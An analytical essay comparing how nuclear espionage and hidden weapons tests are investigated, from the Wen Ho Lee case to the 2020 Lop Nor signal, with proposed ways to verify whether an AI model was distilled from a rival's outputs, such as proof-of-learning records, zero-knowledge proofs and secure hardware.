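Between 1993 and 1997, Lee gathered files from the classified part of the Los Alamos computer system, moved them to the unclassified part and copied them onto tapes. The Senate Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) puts the total at more than 800 megabytes, the equivalent of over 400,000 pages.

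A Senate Intelligence Committee document describes three kinds of material: source code for programs that simulate a thermonuclear explosion, input files with exact descriptions of modern American weapons, and data files that included the results of more than 1,000 nuclear tests. They would presumably be more useful together, because a recipient with all three could compare a program's predictions for a known weapon with the test results.

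Experts disagreed about how much the files would help another state. At Lee's bail hearing in December 1999, Stephen Younger, who oversaw nuclear weapons work at Los Alamos, testified that they could "in the wrong hands, change the global strategic balance". At a hearing in August 2000, another weapons expert, John Richter, denied that the files amounted to a complete design capability. Asked what would happen if a hostile power obtained them, he said he didn't think "it would have any deleterious effect at all", the Los Angeles Times (2000) reports. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, and Walter Goad, a weapons expert there, stated in affidavits that the information was publicly available in various forms. The defence also argued that the data contained significant flaws, according to *U.S. Blunders Undermined Lee Case*.

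Younger testified for prosecutors who wanted to keep Lee in jail, while Agnew and Goad wrote affidavits for the defence. The two sides were also describing different recipients. Younger's warning assumed that the files reached "someone that knew how to use them". A state without experienced designers might get little from them, and Russia already had its own codes and data from hundreds of tests. China had capable designers but had run few tests, so it could have gained more than either.

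Agnew's affidavit is also hard to reconcile with the 2002 study he helped write, which says that transferred codes can reduce the need for tests. He may have thought that codes are generally valuable but that the particular files on Lee's tapes were not.

The FBI could have discovered the copying years earlier. In 1994 it received what the Senate Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight calls "highly credible" information that Lee had helped Chinese scientists with computer codes and software, but it did not examine his computer. When it began investigating him again in 1996, it concentrated on the suspected loss of the W88 warhead design and never asked how that loss related to the codes. It therefore missed the tapes, which the subcommittee believes it could have recovered as late as December 1998.

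### The outcome in court

Prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons data. The indictment accused him of intending to harm the United States or help a foreign power, which would have been difficult to prove, according to a commentary in the Los Angeles Times. APS's *Wen Ho Lee's Settlement* notes that the indictment did not accuse him of giving anything to a foreign power.

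On 13 September 2000, Lee pleaded guilty to one count of keeping a tape he had no right to have outside the secure area. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served, according to its *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000), and dismissed the other 58 counts. Lee declared under penalty of perjury that he had never passed the tapes or files to anyone and had never intended to. He also agreed to explain in writing how he had disposed of seven tapes and any copies, and to answer questions under oath for ten days.

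The FBI's director said in a *Statement for the Record* that learning what had happened to the tapes, and who else might have seen the data, mattered most. More than a year later, the Senate subcommittee reported that the tapes were still missing and that "the entire truth will likely never be known". It thought both sides had lost credibility, the government by mishandling the case and Lee by repeatedly lying to investigators.

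Even without the tapes, somebody might have taken the files from the unclassified computer system. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Spy Case Produces Heavy Fallout, Little Else*, Lee said three passwords protected them. The subcommittee thought even an unsophisticated hacker could have reached them. Nobody has proved that China received the codes by either route.

### States with more and less test experience

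The National Research Council compared what states could do under a test ban. The table gives its main findings for states with different amounts of testing experience:

| State | Possible without nuclear tests | Possible with small tests that might escape detection | Likely to require larger tests that monitors would probably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and China | Maintaining their weapons, and modifying them within the range of past tests | Partly checking their codes and modernising their weapons | New kinds of strategic weapon outside that range |
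| States with few or no tests | A simple fission weapon, if they have the nuclear material | Gaining experience and developing inefficient weapons | Modern thermonuclear weapons that they could rely on |

The 2002 panel was less worried about the second group. It thought inexperienced states would struggle to hide a test and would learn little from one small enough to hide. The 2012 committee agreed about the difficulty but thought such a state might still develop a weapon that threatened its neighbours. The two views are compatible because the 2002 panel was mainly asking what would change the threat to the United States.

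The 2012 study excludes espionage from its scope in a footnote, which is its main limitation in cases of suspected theft. Its findings therefore assume that a state has only its own test data. A state that had stolen another's data could be confident about a wider range of designs than its own tests would justify. The committee does acknowledge elsewhere that a state could develop more advanced weapons without testing if somebody gave it a design that had already passed a test.

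### The Nth Country Experiment

American officials had worried about inexperienced states long before these studies. In May 1964 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory began an experiment to find out how easily an unnamed "Nth country" could design a nuclear weapon. It hired three physicists who had just finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons work, the third to replace one who left. They had basic computing and technical support but could use only unclassified information.

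The experiment ended in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. The summary declassified in 2003 is heavily redacted, but the laboratory's weapons experts apparently judged the team's design credible.

If three beginners could design a basic weapon from library sources in the 1960s, a state could do so today without stealing anything. The existence of such a design is therefore no more evidence of espionage than a model's correct answer is evidence of distillation.

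The experiment supports a narrower conclusion about a warhead like the W88. The physicists were trying to design a weapon that would matter to a small country, not one compact enough for a modern missile, and they never built or exploded it. The experts who judged the design credible had experience of real tests. An actual Nth country's designers would have lacked that experience, so they would have been less certain that their weapon would work.

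### Why no test appeared

Suppose that a state deploys a new warhead and nobody has observed a test of it. The designers may have used stolen code, relied on the state's own earlier tests, tested the warhead in secret, or accepted a greater risk that it would fail. Each explanation leads an inspector to look for different evidence:

| Explanation | Observations that favour it | What else might account for them |
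|---|---|---|
| Stolen code or test data | Copied files, a witness, or a warhead unlike any the state has tested but similar to the victim's | For the similarity alone, an independent design |
| The state's own earlier data | Known tests of similar warheads | Those tests may have involved stolen information |
| A hidden test | Seismic waves, radioactive gas, or unusual activity at a test site | Earthquakes, mining, background radioactivity or permitted experiments |
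| Greater uncertainty | A simple or cautious design, or documents that record doubts | A cautious design would also suit a state that had stolen code |

The absence of an observed test does little to choose among them. The odds rule extends to several explanations:

$$P(H_i\mid E)=\frac{P(H_i)\,P(E\mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E\mid H_j)}$$

Here $H_i$ is the hypothesis that the $i$th of the four explanations is the main one, assuming for simplicity that only one is, and $E$ is the fact that monitors have detected no test. Suppose an inspector first gives each explanation a probability of 25%. If monitors would detect a test of the necessary size 90% of the time, detecting none lowers the probability of a hidden test to about 3% and raises each of the others to about 32%, so stolen code is still no more likely than the state's own data. If the test could have been so small that monitors had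 only a 10% chance of detecting it, a hidden test would still have a probability of about 23%.

Good monitoring can therefore make a hidden test unlikely, but it can't distinguish theft from the two remaining explanations. It works best against a state developing a new kind of weapon, which Holdren and colleagues note usually takes several tests, each of which could be detected. It works less well against a state that already has a tested blueprint, which may need only one test.

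France is a public example of a state relying on its own data. The National Research Council reports that the French government did not think it could guarantee identical copies of ageing warheads without nuclear tests, so it planned replacements based on a "robust" concept that it had validated in its last series of tests in 1995. Those tests are enough to explain a new French warhead that appears without a recent test, though an outsider might suspect foreign help. France was also relying on caution, because a robust design reduces the need for precise prediction.

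South Africa built six nuclear weapons without a nuclear test and later dismantled them. The weapons were simple enough for their designers to be fairly confident they would work. Relying on an advanced warhead that had never had a nuclear test would be much riskier, though Holdren and colleagues note that other governments may demand less certainty than the American government does.

China's tests in the 1990s could also explain its later warheads, because it could have developed the DF-31's warhead from their data without testing again. But American officials suspected that China had drawn on the W88 for those tests. If they were right, China's own data would partly reflect stolen information, and an inspector couldn't treat testing and theft as alternative explanations.

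The program itself would provide the best technical evidence that a code was stolen. A code adjusted to fit American test data might make the same unusual errors as the original when applied to an unfamiliar design. But an inspector would need access to the suspected state's code to find those errors, and with that access could probably recognise copied lines more easily.

### The seismic signal of June 2020

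In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, cited a magnitude 2.75 signal from the Lop Nor test site, recorded by a station in Kazakhstan 720 kilometres away. He said the signal came from a single explosion and did not fit an earthquake or mining. He also said China had muffled the blast by setting it off in a large underground chamber, a method called decoupling.

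The station belongs to the international organisation that monitors nuclear tests. The organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said the station had recorded two very small events, 12 seconds apart. The organisation's network can detect events consistent with nuclear explosions equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and both events were far below that level. He said nobody could establish their cause with confidence "with this data alone".

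Floyd's statement neither confirms a test nor rules one out. Yeaw said he had looked at additional data, and the National Research Council noted in 2012 that American monitoring was better than the international system's but largely secret. If the government has stronger evidence, outsiders can't evaluate it. They also can't easily reconcile the single explosion Yeaw described with the two events Floyd described without a fuller analysis of the recording.

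China called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and said that Washington was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. China's last officially acknowledged test was in 1996. The 2012 committee had warned that nobody could rule out very small tests at Lop Nor without access to the site. But it found it unclear what China would gain from them, since China apparently had little experience using such tests.

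If the 2020 event was a nuclear test, China might have been checking a code or resolving a problem with an existing warhead. That would favour a hidden test as the explanation for a later modification, but it wouldn't show where the code came from, because a state could use the same test to check a program it had written or one it had stolen.

On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Trevithick (2026) connects the experiment to the kind of secret testing Washington alleges in China in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*. The 2012 committee had recommended research on how decoupling works in different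 kinds of rock. Analysts may be able to use the new measurements to reinterpret the 2020 signal, but only if they can allow for the differences between the American site and Lop Nor.

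## Proposed ways to verify how a model or weapon was developed

A developer accused of distillation cannot clear itself just by publishing its model's weights and passing every lineage test. It could answer the accusation more fully if it had kept a training record that others could check. Researchers have proposed several kinds of record since 2021, but none works if the developer kept no record during training.

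### Rerunning parts of the training

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed the basic method, partly so that an owner could prove it had trained a model that someone else had stolen. The developer saves checkpoints of the model's weights at regular intervals during training, along with the settings, a list of the examples used at each step, and hashes of those examples. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character, so the developer can't swap the data later. To check a segment of the training, the auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the steps that followed, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

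Repeating a training computation never exactly reproduces the original result, because processors introduce small random differences that build up. When Jia and colleagues repeated single steps for a small image classifier, the results differed from the originals by about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and the same order of data, the difference was 95.5% of that distance. An auditor therefore has to check short segments of the run.

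A thief with only the finished weights could train them a little further and claim that the stolen weights were a random starting point. Jia and colleagues therefore require starting weights that pass a statistical test of randomness, or a valid record for the model they came from. For the small classifier, weights failed the test after an average of seven training steps. A company that built its model on Qwen would need a record from Alibaba as well as its own.

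Storing checkpoints is a problem for large models. One checkpoint of DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per weight, so a thousand would take up 1.3 petabytes. *SciCheck* (2026) reduces the storage needed by committing to all the checkpoints from one pass through the data with a single fingerprint, then keeping only the segments the auditor selects. For a language model trained in only one pass, each fingerprint would have to cover a shorter period for this to help.

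Jia and colleagues suggested rerunning the segments where the weights changed most, because forged records tend to contain large jumps. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that a forger can control which segments the auditor checks by making the genuine steps the largest, so that the auditor never reruns the fake ones. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how training works.

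*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to establish what data a developer used to train a model. The developer gives the auditor its data, code and checkpoints. The developer must also derive the model's random starting weights and the order of the training data from a hash of the whole dataset. If the developer later replaces stolen text with permitted text, the hash changes, and the data order derived from it will no longer fit the checkpoints.

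Another check relies on the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. The auditor tests for this with 1% of the text from each segment, which takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training. In experiments with a GPT-2 model, the check exposed invented checkpoints and detected when the developer had skipped even 5% of the text it declared.

Someone hiding distillation is more likely to add text than to skip it, and this check can't detect added text because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Rerunning the segment exposes added text even when it makes up only 5% of the segment's data. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could escape detection by adding a modest amount of text to a few segments. Their protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the training data don't exist in advance.

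### The chance of catching a false record

Suppose a developer divides a training run into 1,000 segments and makes an entry for each, with fingerprints of its text and its final checkpoint. It can chain the entries together, as in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026):

$$h_t=H\left(h_{t-1}\,\|\,e_t\right)$$

Here $e_t$ is the entry for segment $t$, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ joins the two pieces. Changing entry 400 would change every later fingerprint, so once the developer has published $h_{1000}$, it can't revise an earlier entry without creating a mismatch.

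The auditor then picks $n$ of the $N$ segments at random and reruns them. The order matters, because a developer who knew the choice beforehand could keep those segments honest. If $k$ segments are false and a rerun always exposes a false one, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-\binom{N-k}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

| False segments out of 1,000 | 20 rerun (2% of the training) | 100 rerun (10%) | 300 rerun (30%) |
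|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% | 97% |
| 100 | 88% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Random sampling works well if the developer has falsified a large share of the record, but distillation may need only a small share of it. In a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, ten billion tokens of a teacher's text would fit in one segment. An auditor who reran 20 random segments would miss that segment 98% of the time.

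The auditor would do better to rerun the last stages in full, since a small amount of a teacher's text is most useful in those stages. According to DeepSeek's figures, rerunning all of V3's post-training would cost less than a tenth as much as rerunning 20 random segments. Reinforcement learning would still need a separate check, perhaps using the model's saved attempts and their scores.

### Checking without seeing the data

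An auditor who reruns the training gets the developer's data and weights, which are trade secrets. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public trust to oversee training data, predicts that commercial developers will hesitate for this reason.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing what went into it. The developer publishes fingerprints of its data and weights, then generates a proof that the declared training procedure produced those weights from that data. But *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an image network. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about six months.

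Liang and colleagues address the much easier problem of proving how a finished model scores. The developer commits to the model's weights, the auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves the model's loss on them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The proof doesn't show how the model was trained.

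The protocol might still help in a distillation dispute. The test by Rawat and colleagues needs only the losses of two versions of a model on the candidate teachers' answers, and the protocol can compare a model with an earlier version. A company could therefore, in principle, prove the test's result while keeping both versions secret. Liang and colleagues did not try this, and the auditor would still need to know that the earlier version was genuine and that customers were using the later one.

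*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes software that records each training update as it happens. The record contains fingerprints of the text and of the weights before and after the update, and the software immediately reruns a random 1% of the updates. For a model with 2 billion weights, this added at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory used. Someone with the record can later check whether the developer used a particular text. However, the software runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate the disguised program that signs the record, which is a lot to assume about a company or state with a strong reason to cheat.

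Secure hardware moves that trust to the chip maker. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or change, then sign a statement of what ran. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) used an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 to sign fingerprints of the data, the starting model and the trained model. This made training GPT-2 take 0.014% longer when the data fitted in memory and 5.6% longer when it didn't. Fine-tuning models with about 4 to 8 billion weights took at most 2.3% longer. These figures exclude any time added by the protected mode itself.

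Chantasantitam and colleagues used one graphics processor, but large models need several linked together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection that covers linked processors. Older equipment is harder to use because most widely available protected areas are on ordinary processors, which *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) considers impractical for full-scale training. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude physical attacks on the hardware, which is a serious gap if the suspect owns the data centre.

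### An honest record of a rival's text

Suppose the developer of the 3-billion-parameter student in the earlier example follows all these rules. It lists its 1,000 GPT-OSS-120B answers as "mathematics solutions, purchased", publishes their fingerprint and trains on exactly that file. The auditor could rerun every segment and find that they all match. Only the file's description is false, and rerunning the training wouldn't reveal that because the training doesn't use the description.

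More computing power or better cryptography wouldn't show who wrote the answers in a training file. A zero-knowledge proof would show only that the model was trained on that file, and a secure chip would only sign the file's fingerprint. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) calls verification of training "hollow without credible claims about the data".

The record is still useful because it commits the developer to a particular text. An auditor can ask to see the contract under which the developer bought the solutions, or compare the file with the logs of the suspected teacher model.

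### South Korea's definition of an original model

South Korea's science ministry had to define what counted as original development for its sovereign AI programme, for which Upstage built Solar Open. It asked the teams to design and pretrain their own models, and did not accept fine-tuned versions of foreign ones. On 15 January 2026 it announced the results of the first round and dropped two teams, Naver Cloud and NC AI, instead of the planned one.

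NC AI lost on its overall score. Naver Cloud was among the top four on score, but its model's vision encoder, which turns images into numbers, used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver said it chose the encoder for compatibility and built the core of the model itself. The ministry accepted that developers use open-source components, but said an original model must at least start from newly initialised weights that the team trains itself. Upstage stayed in despite the accusation over Solar Open.

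Nobody disputed where Naver's encoder came from, so the decision depended on the definition. If the ministry had excluded only models whose language component was foreign, Naver might have stayed.

Inspectors can test compliance with the ministry's rule by comparing weights. But a student model trained from random weights on a foreign model's answers would satisfy the rule. To exclude such a model, the ministry would need a rule about training data, and records to check compliance.

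### Deposits, blind tests and a neutral examiner

Even when a developer has kept no training record, a regulator could prepare for disputes over its future models by asking it to deposit a version of each model at every major stage, or to publish the version's fingerprint and keep the file. One of these versions could then serve as the reference model in the test by Rawat and colleagues. This would prevent the developer from choosing a convenient version after an accusation, but a version that had already learned from the teacher would still be a poor reference.

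Blind tests would show how far to trust the examiners. Testers would train some models with a teacher and others independently, then ask the examiners to tell which were which without labels. The independent models matter most, because the published experiments included so few. If a method wrongly flagged none of 59 independent models, its false positive rate would be below 5% with 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below 1% would take 299 models with no false positives. Training that many might be affordable for small models but not for ones the size of Kimi K3, and a rate measured on small models might not hold for large ones.

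A neutral examiner with access to both the provider's logs and the developer's training data could learn the most. The examiner would search for answers that appear in both. In the earlier example built from provider logs, finding the answers in a verified training record would raise the probability that the developer had trained on them from 53% to about 95%. The only remaining doubt would be about who owned the accounts.

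The provider could also cheat by adding the developer's data to its logs after seeing it, so both sides should publish fingerprints of their files before the examiner opens either side's. The examiner would also have to check whether the answers were available in a public dataset, and might miss answers that another model had rewritten. A watermark could help identify answers that had been only slightly reworded.

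Lists of suspicious accounts can't replace this comparison. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its new detection system has a false positive rate below 0.1%. Even at that rate, checking a million innocent accounts could flag up to 1,000 of them. An examiner could measure the rate by having ordinary customers send requests that resemble distillation.

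It seems unlikely that a Chinese developer would give its data to an American examiner, or that Anthropic would give its logs to a Chinese one. Choi and colleagues suggest checking the data on an isolated computer system that both sides trust. Cryptography may eventually make this easier. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights and auditors later request calculations on them. Auditors could request a search for a provider's answers, but the developer would first have to prove how it trained the model, which is still the expensive part.

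### How much proof sanctions require

The US government can restrict exports to a company on much less evidence than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a jury needed to convict Sinovel. Officials can add a company to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which imposes these restrictions, if they have "reasonable cause to believe", based on "specific and articulable facts", that the company is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved.

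The rules don't set a percentage for reasonable cause. Provider logs that tied accounts to a company might well be enough to establish it, even if they couldn't show that the company had trained a model on the answers. By mid-October 2026, the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the list over distillation, according to Zhou.

Congress has so far focused on what the government buys. A House bill introduced on 1 October, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern". Officials could apply it by checking who made a model, without proving distillation.

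The Senate's proposed defence bill for 2027 would raise the question of how to prove that an American model was derived from a Chinese one, the reverse of the accusations against Moonshot and DeepSeek. Zhou reports that section 1651 would bar from the Defense Department models made by named Chinese developers and models "substantially derived" from them, including by distillation. An American company could therefore lose a contract because its model was trained on DeepSeek's answers.

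Zhou's account gives no threshold for "substantially" and no standard of proof. Inspectors could usually recognise a fine-tuned copy from its weights. For a distilled model, they would have to decide how much of it came from the Chinese teacher, which is the hardest thing to determine from a released model. A rule that required suppliers to declare their training data and punished false declarations would be easier to enforce.

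### What test-ban inspectors look for

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which countries began signing in 1996, avoids some of these problems because its scope is narrower. It bans nuclear explosions, and its monitoring system is designed to detect them. The plan calls for 321 stations that record seismic waves, record sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, or sample the air for radioactive material, with 16 laboratories to support them. All member states receive the data, so an accused country can examine the same recordings as its accuser.

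If the treaty enters into force, a member could also request an on-site inspection, which would need the approval of 30 of the 51 members of the executive council. Inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for as long as 130 days. They might measure aftershocks, look for disturbed ground and test for radioactive gas. They would try to establish whether a nuclear explosion had taken place and, if possible, who was responsible. The inspected country could protect sensitive information unrelated to that question.

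AI disputes have no comparable body, and most training leaves nothing for a distant station to detect. A shared system for training records would at least give both sides the same evidence, but it would have the same limit as the test ban. Inspectors visiting Lop Nor after one of China's tests in the 1990s might have confirmed the explosion and learned something about its size. Any evidence that the designers had used information about the W88 would have been in their files and computers, which the treaty gives inspectors no right to search.
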